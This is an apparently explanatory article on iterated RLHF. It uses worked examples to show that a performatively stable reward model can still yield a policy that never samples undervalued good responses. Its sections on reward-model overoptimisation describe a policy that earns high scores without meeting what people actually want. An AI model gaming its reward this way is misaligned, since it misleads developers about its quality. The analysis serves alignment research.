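# Why a reward model accurate on its own induced distribution can still yield a bad policy

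## The retraining loop and what performative stability means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers ask judges, who may be people or other AI models, to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and train the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. The literature calls the language model the policy, since only the probability it gives to each possible response to a prompt matters here.

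A policy trained this way writes different responses from the ones the judges compared, so developers often collect new comparisons on its outputs, refit the reward model, and train the policy again, repeating this for several rounds. The process may settle at a point where the reward model already predicts the judges' picks on the current policy's outputs as well as any model of its kind can, so refitting changes nothing. Machine-learning researchers call such a model performatively stable. Stability does not show that the training has worked, because it concerns only predictions about the outputs this one policy produces. The policy can still be much worse than another the developers could train, for largely independent reasons. For example, it may never sample the best responses, or the judges may approve of the wrong ones.

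### One round of RLHF

The first round starts with a policy that has already learned from example responses how to follow instructions. It receives a prompt $x$ and produces two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a judge picks one. Many such picks make up the training data for the reward model, which turns a prompt and a response into a single number, $r(x,y)$. To get from two numbers to a prediction about a choice, most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

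$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that the judge picks the first response, as do scores of 12 and 11. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy trained on the scores. A reward model "unchanged" by retraining is therefore one that stays the same apart from such constants.

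Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that minimise the average cross-entropy loss, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. If the model gives a response a 73% chance of winning, the loss is 0.313 when that response wins and 1.313 when it loses. If the model scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, whichever wins.

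Then comes the policy. If developers simply trained it for the highest score, it would drift towards whatever responses the reward model happens to overrate, so they charge it for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one it started as. The policy $\pi$ is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of it. This problem has an exact solution:

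$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out in a few lines, consists of rewriting the objective. For any candidate policy $q$ it equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $q$. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $q$ is $\pi_r$.

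The trained policy can change sharply with $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and B scores one point higher. The trained policy then gives B 23% of the time with $\beta=1$, 86% with $\beta=0.25$, and 99.96% with $\beta=0.1$. A response that the reference policy never gives stays at probability zero, whatever its score. In real systems $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, so developers approximate the formula with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

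### Why developers repeat it

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed "iterated online RLHF", which repeats the whole procedure. The researchers had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and they attributed this to a shortage of data there. A policy trained for high scores produces the kind of outputs that were scarce, so they had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies on the mixture, and repeated the process. To check that the benefit did not come merely from having more data, they trained two policies on datasets of equal size, only one of which included comparisons from later rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with those comparisons.

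That project typically ran on a weekly cycle, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and the practice has since spread. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the RLHF pipeline is rarely a single pass in production, and *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes leading developers as having moved to repeated rounds. The latter paper writes the reward model's loss as an average over responses that the *current policy* produces, and that policy is itself trained against the reward model. This is an unusual statistical problem because changing the reward model changes the data later used to assess and refit it.

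### Predictions that change what they predict

This kind of feedback predates RLHF. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave such cases a common mathematical form and introduced the term "performative stability".

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a predictive model and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss on a data point $z$. Ordinary learning theory assumes one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}$, a function that takes each model $\theta$ to the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of the data that people will observe once somebody puts that model to use. This is the model's induced distribution. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss there:

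$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Two different properties might now count as "best". A model $\theta_{\text{PO}}$ is *performatively optimal* if no model has a lower performative risk, with each model facing the data that it induces itself. A model $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ is *performatively stable* if

$$\theta_{\text{PS}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

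In this last formula, the distribution is fixed while $\theta$ varies. No other model does better than a stable model on the data the stable model induces, so retraining on that data can return the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $x$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the forecaster announces a probability of heads equal to $\tfrac12+\theta x$. The announcement changes the actual probability of heads, which is $\tfrac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x$. Here $\mu$ is the bias the coin would have without the forecast's influence, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the forecast shifts the probability. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0.

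With $\mu=0.2$, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $x=+1$ (the other case is symmetric), a forecaster who starts at $\theta=0$ announces 0.5 and sees heads 70% of the time, so retraining moves $\theta$ to 0.2. The coin now lands heads 74% of the time, so $\theta$ moves to 0.24, then to 0.248. The sequence converges to the stable point $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)=0.25$, where the forecast and the coin's actual probability of heads are both 0.75. The expected loss there is $0.75\times0.25=0.1875$.

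The performative optimum is at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)=0.333$. The forecast there is 0.833, but the coin lands heads only 76.7% of the time. The expected loss is still slightly lower than at the stable point, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated forecast moves the probability of heads further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict. Compared with the stable point, the forecast error adds 0.0044 to the loss, while the gain in predictability subtracts 0.0086. The optimum is not stable, because a forecaster who retrained from it would drop the exaggeration and move back towards 0.25.

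The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that an optimal model's performative risk can never exceed a stable model's. It also explains that stability is much easier to verify, because checking it requires only the model in use and the data that model induces, while checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have induced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is sufficiently well-behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. But that result, too, is about the quality of predictions and not about which outcomes occur, which matters for a language model's text even though it doesn't for the coin.

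### The reward model as a performative predictor

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applies these definitions to RLHF in an appendix to its retraining experiments. The predictive model is the reward model, with parameters $\phi$. The distribution map takes $\phi$ to the data produced by training a policy against $r_\phi$ and sampling its responses to prompts. For pairwise comparisons, the correspondence is as follows.

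| Term | Biased coin | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use | the forecast, $\theta$ | the reward model, $\phi$ |
| Data point | a feature and the result of a toss | a prompt, two responses and the judge's pick |
| Distribution map | the forecast shifts the coin's bias | developers train a policy against the reward model, sample pairs from it and have judges label them |
| Loss | squared error | cross-entropy |
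| Stable model | $\theta=0.25$ | refitting on its own policy's outputs gives no improvement |
| Optimal model | $\theta=0.333$ | lowest cross-entropy of all reward models, each on its own policy's outputs |

In the plain case that the table describes, the reward model trains only on outputs of the latest policy. Some developers also keep old comparisons in the training mixture, so their data combine the induced distribution with a fixed older one. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the Llama 2 developers, for example, started with about 1.5 million open-source pairs and kept them in throughout.

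An important difference between the two columns is that the forecast changes how the coin lands for a given $x$, whereas a reward model changes which responses are compared. The judge's choice between two given responses stays the same, unless the judge's tastes shift with what they read. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that changing only how often inputs appear does not change the best predictor, as long as every input keeps some probability and the model class is unrestricted. This is because the best prediction for each input does not depend on how often that input appears.

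For RLHF, this describes an ideal case. Given unlimited labels, judges who follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores, the first fit would match the judges on every pair the policy could produce, and later rounds would not change it. Real reward models have limited capacity, and the policy may produce some pairs too rarely for them to be of any use. In the example of A and B with $\beta=0.1$, only about 8 comparisons in 10,000 would compare A with B.

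Wolf and colleagues conclude from their mapping that a stable reward model "would not be over-optimised" and would still perform optimally on its induced distribution. The second claim restates the definition of stability. They offer the first as an intuition, and it needs its own argument. By overoptimisation they mean that a policy earns high scores without satisfying what people actually want. Whether this happens depends on the true reward $U$, which is how good a response really is and which the reward model and the judges may both get wrong. Neither the definition of stability nor that of performative optimality includes $U$. The performatively optimal reward model is therefore the one with the most predictable comparisons, which may not be the one that yields the best policy.

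Stability requires $r_\phi$ to have the lowest expected loss of any reward model in its class on comparisons between outputs of the policy trained against $r_\phi$. This can be a very weak requirement, because $r_\phi$ only has to do as well as the other models in its class. If the class has only one member, that member is stable however bad it is.

The lowest achievable loss also may not be low, even for a reward model that is exactly right about the judges. In the example with A and B and $\beta=0.25$, if the judges pick B over A 73% of the time, as a one-point gap predicts, refitting cannot improve the reward model, so it is stable. About 24% of the pairs set A against B, and the expected loss on those is 0.582 because judges who split 73 to 27 are only partly predictable. The other pairs contain two copies of the same response, so a judge can only guess, and the loss is 0.693. The average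 loss is 0.666, compared with 0.693 for a reward model that scores every response the same.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports something similar in practice. The reward model from its last round predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy on comparisons from the initial policies, 70% on responses selected from several candidates for their high scores, and 67% on outputs of the repeatedly retrained policies. The researchers took the decline to mean that better responses are harder to tell apart. If so, accuracy fell while the policy improved, and the level of a reward model's loss is a poor guide to the quality of the policy's outputs.

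A stable reward model may not exist, and retraining may fail to find one that does. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which retraining alternates between two models forever. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable model can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium once the data respond strongly enough to the model. Wolf and colleagues warn that with PPO a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy, which voids the usual guarantee of convergence. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a learner can avoid these obstacles by randomising over several models. From here on, we assume that retraining has nonetheless reached a single stable reward model and that developers have trained a policy against it.

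## Why accuracy on the policy's own outputs does not bound its shortfall

A stable reward model can be suboptimal in two separate ways. Another reward model might have a lower prediction loss on the outputs it would itself induce, and another policy might have a higher true reward than the one the developers obtained. The policy's shortfall is this difference in true reward. Research on performative prediction has mostly studied the gap in prediction loss. That gap can be large, but closing it would not close the gap in true reward and may widen it.

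### A stable model can have the highest performative risk

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that, for some problems with a well-behaved loss, the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all models. The gap between that risk and the lowest can be made arbitrarily large by choosing the problem.

Their construction is short. A model has one parameter $\theta$, which may lie anywhere between $-1$ and $1$. Putting the model to use produces a single data point, $z=\varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is

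$$\ell(z;\theta)=-b\,\theta z+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$$

The constant $b$ measures how strongly the data affect the best choice of $\theta$, and $\gamma$ is the curvature of the loss. (Miller and colleagues write $\beta$ for $b$, but here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.) Take $b=\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.75$.

Retraining holds the data fixed at $z=0.75\,\theta_t$, where $\theta_t$ is the current parameter, and minimises $-0.75\,\theta_t\theta+\tfrac12\theta^2$. The minimum is at $\theta=0.75\,\theta_t$, so each round multiplies the parameter by 0.75. Starting from 1, the parameter falls to 0.75 after one round and 0.056 after ten. It converges to 0, the only stable point.

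For the performative risk, the data have to move along with the model. Substituting $z=0.75\,\theta$ into the loss gives

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=-0.75\,\theta^2+0.5\,\theta^2=-0.25\,\theta^2$$

This is 0 at the stable point and negative everywhere else, with a minimum of $-0.25$ at $\theta=1$ and $\theta=-1$. Retraining from $\theta=1$ therefore starts at the best possible model and ends at the worst.

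Each round still appears to improve the model. At $\theta=1$ the data point is 0.75, and moving to $\theta=0.75$ lowers the loss on that point from $-0.25$ to $-0.281$. But using the new model moves the data point to 0.5625, which raises the loss to $-0.141$.

The loss can be negative because it measures the forecast's error relative to that of a forecast of zero. With $b=\gamma=1$ it equals $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2-\tfrac12z^2$, which is half the squared error of forecasting $\theta$ minus half the squared error of forecasting zero. At $\theta=1$ the forecast is off by 0.25 but does far better than a forecast of zero. At $\theta=0$ the forecast is perfect, but only because the outcome is always zero, so it has no advantage over a forecast of zero. If $\theta$ may range from $-R$ to $R$, the gap between the stable model and the best one is $0.25R^2$, which grows without bound as $R$ increases.

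Whether this happens depends on the strength of the feedback, $\varepsilon$. Retraining is certain to converge if $\varepsilon<\gamma/b$, which is 1 in the example. The stable point has the highest performative risk if $\varepsilon>\gamma/(2b)$, which is 0.5. So for $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 1, retraining is certain to converge to the worst model. With weaker feedback, such as $\varepsilon=0.4$, the performative risk is $0.1\,\theta^2$ and the same stable point is the best model.

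### When stable and optimal models lie close together

Perdomo and colleagues had earlier proved a bound on the distance between any stable model and any performatively optimal one:

$$\|\theta_{\text{PO}}-\theta_{\text{PS}}\|\le\frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

The bound depends on three quantities. The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the parameters. This is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least total of probability times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into the other. $L_z$ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in the parameters at least as fast as the parabola $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$, where $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature.

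The proof bounds, from below and above, how much the optimal model's loss rises when it is evaluated on the stable model's data instead of its own. Let $d$ be the distance between the two models. The stable model has the lowest loss on its own data, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss on that data is at least $\gamma d^2/2$ higher. The optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data, so the rise is at least $\gamma d^2/2$. The two data distributions are at most $\varepsilon d$ apart, so the rise is at most $L_z\varepsilon d$. Therefore $\gamma d^2/2 \le L_z\varepsilon d$, and dividing by $d$ gives $d \le 2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$.

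In the coin example, the bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083, so the bound is loose but informative. In Miller and colleagues' example, $L_z=1$ and the bound is 1.5, but every permitted value of $\theta$ is within 1 of the stable point, so the bound is uninformative. Widening the permitted range does not help, because $L_z$ grows with it.

*Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) bounds the risk itself. If no two induced distributions are more than $B$ apart, and the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the data move, then the stable model's performative risk exceeds the minimum by at most $LB$. Zhao also points out that the gap disappears if all the induced distributions have the same irreducible error, which is the loss that remains even for the best predictor of a distribution. A stable model reaches the irreducible error of the distribution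 it induces, and no model can go below the irreducible error of its own, so a stable model must then be optimal. Reward models do not meet this condition, since a preference between A and B is easier to predict than one between two copies of the same response.

The distance bound also fits reward models poorly, because it grows when the loss has low curvature or the data are highly sensitive to the scores. The Bradley–Terry loss does not change when every score for a prompt rises by the same amount, so it is not strongly convex unless developers fix that shared amount or add a penalty on the parameters. Even then, its curvature in the score difference falls from 0.25 for equal scores to 0.007 for scores five points apart. The data may also be highly sensitive. In the example of A and B, the policy's probability of B can change with B's score at a rate of up to $1/(4\beta)$, or 2.5 per point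 with $\beta=0.1$.

A better retraining procedure would not remove the gap between the stable point and the optimal point. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, a 2026 paper, describes this gap as intrinsic to the problem and independent of the algorithm. Miller and colleagues argue that to do better than a stable point, a learner has to anticipate how the data will respond, whereas retraining only reacts to changes in the data.

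### Lower performative risk can mean a worse policy

Suppose developers did all this and found the reward model with the lowest performative risk. The two-response example shows what they might get. Assume that B is truly one point better than A, the judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula with those true rewards, and $\beta=0.25$. The stable reward model then scores B one point higher than A, and the policy trained against it achieves the best possible trade-off between true reward and the KL penalty.

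The performatively optimal reward model scores B only about 0.65 points higher. Its policy gives B 60% of the time.

| | Stable reward model | Performatively optimal reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of B minus score of A | 1 | 0.65 |
| How often the policy gives B | 86% | 60% |
| Share of pairs that compare A with B | 24% | 48% |
| Loss on those pairs | 0.582 | 0.595 |
| Performative risk | 0.666 | 0.646 |
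| Average true reward (A = 0, B = 1) | 0.86 | 0.60 |

When the reward model understates B's advantage, the policy mixes the two responses more evenly, so twice as many pairs compare A with B. Those are the only pairs on which any model can predict better than chance. The reward model predicts each of them slightly less well, but its performative risk still falls because there are more of them. In this example, the policy that goes with the stable reward model had no shortfall, and minimising performative risk created one.

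The example is favourable to stability because the stable reward model happens to match the true reward. To see what stability implies when the two may differ, we need to relate a reward model's errors to the shortfall of the policy trained on it.

### The shortfall inequality

Developers train the policy $p$ to maximise the KL-penalised score under $r$. To measure how good a policy really is, replace $r$ by the true reward $U$ and keep the same penalty:

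$$J_U(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[U]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Both are for a single prompt, and one averages over prompts at the end. Let $q$ be a better policy, for instance the one that maximises $J_U$. The shortfall of $p$ relative to $q$ is $J_U(q)-J_U(p)$. Adding and subtracting $J_r(q)$ and $J_r(p)$ splits it into three parts:

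$$J_U(q)-J_U(p)=\underbrace{J_U(q)-J_r(q)}_{\mathbb{E}_q[U-r]}+\underbrace{J_r(q)-J_r(p)}_{\le\,0}+\underbrace{J_r(p)-J_U(p)}_{\mathbb{E}_p[r-U]}$$

In the outer two parts, both objectives charge the same policy the same KL penalty, so the penalties cancel and only the difference between $U$ and $r$ remains. The middle part cannot be positive, because $p$ maximises $J_r$. Therefore

$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_q[U-r]+\mathbb{E}_p[r-U]$$

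The term $\mathbb{E}_q[U-r]$ is the average amount by which the reward model undervalues the better policy's outputs, and $\mathbb{E}_p[r-U]$ is the average amount by which it overvalues the outputs of the policy the developers have. If the reward model is nowhere off by more than $\eta$, the shortfall is at most $2\eta$. If the reinforcement-learning algorithm doesn't reach the maximum of $J_r$, the remaining gap is added to the right-hand side.

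*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* gives an exact version. When $p$ exactly solves the penalised problem, the middle part equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, so the true shortfall is smaller than the bound by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. This difference can be large when $p$ and $q$ differ a lot.

The inequality shows that retraining helps with the overvaluation term. This term is a problem for a developer who trains a reward model once, on a fixed set of comparisons, because the policy shifts towards responses that the model overrates. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* adds a statistical difficulty. The usual estimates of average error do not apply, because the reward model's errors and the policy's outputs both depend on the same data. Collecting new labels on $p$'s own outputs addresses this directly, since it tests the reward model on the responses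 the policy now produces.

But new labels on $p$'s outputs do not reduce the undervaluation term $\mathbb{E}_q[U-r]$ when $q$ produces outputs that $p$ rarely does. Performative stability is a condition only on $p$'s outputs, so it can keep the overvaluation term small while the undervaluation term is as large as the true reward of the missing outputs allows.

### What comparisons between the policy's own outputs can reveal

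This account needs a refinement for pairwise data, because comparisons determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding a constant $c$ to every score lowers $\mathbb{E}_q[U-r]$ by $c$ and raises $\mathbb{E}_p[r-U]$ by $c$, so the bound stays the same but the two terms trade places. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses a form of the bound for a related objective in which this is easy to see. Written as a sum over responses, it is

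$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\sum_y\big(U(y)-r(y)\big)\big(q(y)-p(y)\big)$$

Both policies' probabilities add up to one, so a constant in the first bracket contributes nothing.

If a reward model predicts comparisons between $p$'s outputs perfectly, its error $U-r$ is the same for all of them. We can then choose the additive constant in $r$ to make this error zero, which removes the overvaluation term and leaves only the error on the better policy's outputs in the bound. We could also describe the same situation by saying that the reward model is right about the better policy's outputs and overvalues all of $p$'s by the same amount. We can't distinguish these descriptions by comparing $p$'s outputs with each other, and the difference doesn't affect the choice of policy.

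*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes comparisons from ratings on an absolute scale, for example from 1 to 5. If judges reliably rated each of $p$'s outputs on such a scale, the developers would learn how good those outputs were and could notice if the reward model overvalued all of them, but they would still learn nothing about outputs that nobody rated.

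Responses A and B illustrate the sizes involved. The reference policy again gives A 90% of the time. Suppose A has true reward 0 and the reward model scores it correctly, but scores B two points too high or too low. The judges' picks follow the true rewards. The "possible gain" is the most that any refit could lower the average loss on the policy's own pairs. The shortfall is exact and is measured against the policy that maximises $J_U$.

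| True reward of B | Score of B | $\beta$ | Policy gives B | Pairs that compare A with B | Possible gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0019 | 0.48 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.001% | 0.000005 | 0.78 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 86% | 24% | 0.11 | 1.23 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.08% | 0.0004 | 1.22 |

When the reward model overvalues B and $\beta$ is 0.25, the policy still gives A often enough for judges to compare the two, so refitting would show the error at once. With $\beta=0.1$, the shortfall is almost the same, but the possible gain is about 300 times smaller. The policy gives B nearly every time, so the judges mostly compare two copies of B and can rarely say that A is better. When the reward model undervalues B, the error is hard to see at both values of $\beta$ because the policy rarely gives B.

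If the class includes a reward model that scores B correctly, none of these four is exactly stable, because a refit on unlimited data would detect even the smallest gain. A refit on 10,000 comparisons could miss it. The first row would have about 40 pairs that compare A with B, which is plenty, but the last would have about 8 and the second most likely none.

The possible gain is a poor guide to the shortfall. Suppose a reward model misjudges a single output by $m$ points relative to all others, and the policy gives that output with probability $t$. At most a fraction $2t$ of the pairs compare it with something else, and on each of them the error adds at most $m$ to the expected loss. The possible gain is therefore at most $2tm$, whatever the better policy does. But the error's contribution to the shortfall bound depends on $q(y)-p(y)$, which may be close to one even when $t$ is close to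 zero.

The average size of the error under $q$ is at most its average size under $p$ multiplied by the largest value of $q(y)/p(y)$. This limit can be loose when $q$ produces some output much more often than $p$ does. In the first row of the table, the better policy produces B 423 times as often as the actual one, so the average error can be small on the actual policy's outputs and large on the better policy's. This is a problem of coverage, meaning how much probability the training data give to the outputs that a better policy would produce.

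Zhao and colleagues' measure of coverage also accounts for what the reward model can learn from other outputs. They divide two candidate reward models' squared disagreement on an output by the models' average squared disagreement on the training data. Their coefficient $D^2$ is the largest such ratio over all outputs and all pairs of candidates. When $D^2$ is large, two candidates can nearly agree on the training data and still differ widely elsewhere. If the reward model can score A and B independently and judges rate single responses, $D^2$ is 10 for data from the reference policy and 492 for data from the policy in the first row.

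Generalisation can make $D^2$ much smaller. If a reward model's scores are weighted sums of $d$ features of a response, and the data-collecting policy is well chosen, $D^2$ can be at most a constant multiple of $d$, however many responses are possible. The reward model may therefore be accurate on outputs that nobody has compared. But this depends on the reward model's structure and the choice of data, and stability guarantees neither.

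### When a stable reward model does give the best policy

There is a favourable case in which stability does imply a good policy. Assume again that the policy is the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, and add four conditions:

1. The policy gives every possible output a positive probability.
2. The developers have unlimited comparisons, so that they minimise the expected loss and not just the loss on a sample.
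3. The class of reward models includes one whose scores equal $U$, at least up to a constant for each prompt. The technical literature calls this realisability.
4. The judges' picks follow $U$: they prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(U(y_1)-U(y_2))$.

Consider one pair of outputs. Let $P_U$ be the judges' actual probability of picking the first, and $P_r$ the probability that the reward model predicts. The expected cross-entropy loss on this pair is

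$$H(P_U)+\mathrm{KL}(P_U\,\|\,P_r)$$

where the entropy $H(P_U)$ measures how unpredictable the judges are on this pair and does not depend on the reward model. The divergence is zero if $P_r=P_U$ and positive otherwise. Since $\sigma$ never takes the same value twice, the two probabilities agree only if the reward model has the right score difference, $r(y_1)-r(y_2)=U(y_1)-U(y_2)$.

The total loss is a weighted average of such terms, in which the pair $(y_1,y_2)$ has weight $p(y_1)\,p(y_2)$. By the third condition, at least one reward model in the class makes every divergence zero at once. A stable reward model must do as well, so it too must make the divergence zero on every pair with positive weight. By the first condition, that is every pair. All its score differences are therefore correct, and

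$$r(x,y)=U(x,y)+c(x)$$

for some constant $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt.

Such a constant does not affect the policy, so the policy trained against $r$ is the one that maximises $J_U$, and its shortfall is zero. The inequality is consistent with this, since its two terms, $-c(x)$ and $c(x)$, cancel.

This argument uses the policy's probabilities only as weights and holds for any positive weights, as in Hardt's result on how often inputs appear. Feedback between the policy and the reward model is therefore harmless under these conditions. A poor policy may make some comparisons extremely rare, but unlimited data make up for this as long as each comparison has a positive frequency.

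Practical systems formally satisfy the first condition. Gauthier and colleagues note that language models compute word probabilities with a softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so every response has some chance of appearing. The second condition does not hold in practice. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* observes that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, which makes it extremely hard for any dataset to cover them all. A pair missing from the data has zero weight in the loss that developers actually minimise, so the argument does not constrain its score difference. The reward model can therefore continue to undervalue good responses. When a policy narrows to a few outputs, most other pairs also disappear from the data.

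If coverage is good, a finite sample can be enough to keep the shortfall small. Zhao and colleagues assume realisability and labels that follow the true reward, and ask how many samples are enough for a shortfall of at most $s$. For their two-stage sampling scheme, the number grows like $1/(\beta s)$ once $s$ is small, compared with $1/s^2$ in earlier analyses. The coverage coefficient affects only a fixed initial number of samples, proportional to $D^2/\beta^2$. This number is modest if the reference policy gives good responses reasonably often, but enormous if it almost never does.

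If the third condition fails, no reward model in the class can be right about every pair, and a refit must trade errors on some pairs against errors on others. The result then depends on how the pairs are weighted, which the policy determines, so the reward model becomes more accurate on the kinds of output the policy produces often and less accurate on the rest. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that RLHF may then miss the optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons and reinforcement learning. In experiments with small neural networks, Gauthier and colleagues found that their iterated training was particularly likely to go wrong when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward.

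If the fourth condition fails because the judges' picks follow some quantity $V$ other than the true reward $U$, the same argument shows that a stable reward model equals $V$ up to a constant and that the policy is the best possible one for $V$. The policy's shortfall in true reward is then at most $\mathbb{E}_q[U-V]+\mathbb{E}_p[V-U]$. More comparisons from the same judges cannot reduce this shortfall, because the reward model already predicts those judges' picks perfectly on every pair of outputs.

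## Good responses that are undervalued and never sampled

Retraining a reward model on the policy's own outputs corrects overrated responses much faster than underrated ones. When the reward model overrates a bad response, the policy starts to produce it, judges compare it with other responses, and the next refit lowers its score. The policy rarely produces a good response that the reward model underrates, so judges hardly ever see it. The data for the next refit then contain little or no evidence that the score is wrong, and the response stays rare.

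Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A1, A2 and B, which the reference policy gives equally often, and let $\beta=0.2$. A1 and A2 have true rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and the reward model scores both correctly. Suppose at first that B is a bad response with a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it at 1.2. The policy then gives B 67% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.32.

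If the developers now sample 5,000 pairs from this policy, about 2,200 of them will compare B with A1 or A2. The reward model predicts that B will beat A1 in 55% of their comparisons, but judges who follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true rewards pick B only 27% of the time. Refitting once on these labels corrects the error by lowering B's score to about 0, which reduces the policy's probability of B to 0.5% and raises the average true reward to 0.94.

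Overvaluation can also be hard to detect if the policy gives the overvalued response so often that most pairs contain two copies of it. But developers can solve this by comparing the policy's outputs with responses from an older policy. They have no equally simple solution for a good response that none of their policies produces.

### When the best response has the lowest score

Now suppose B is the best response, with a true reward of 3.0, but the reward model scores it at −1.0. Everything else stays the same.

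| Response | True reward | Score | $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ | Policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 148.4 | 73.1% |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 54.6 | 26.9% |
| B | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.0067 | 0.0033% |

The policy produces B about 3.3 times in 100,000. A round of 5,000 pairs contains 10,000 responses, and the chance that none of them is B is $(1-0.000033)^{10{,}000}$, or about 72%. In that case the labels compare only A1 and A2, and the reward model's prediction that A1 wins 55% of their comparisons is exactly right. The policy has an average true reward of 0.95, but the best policy under the same KL penalty would reach 3.00.

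With unlimited labels, refitting the reward model would reveal the error, but correcting B's score would lower the average loss by only 0.0001, from 0.691.

The error $U-r$ is zero for A1 and A2, and 4 for B. The better policy $q$ gives B 99.99% of the time, so the undervaluation term $\mathbb{E}_q[U-r]$ in the shortfall inequality is 4.00. The overvaluation term $\mathbb{E}_p[r-U]$ is −0.0001 because the actual policy $p$ occasionally gives B. The bound is therefore 4.00, and all of it comes from B, which the developers will probably not see in the next round. The bound leaves out $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is 2.06 here, so the exact shortfall is 1.94.

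How long the error lasts depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Policy gives B | Average wait for the first B | Average true reward | Best available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
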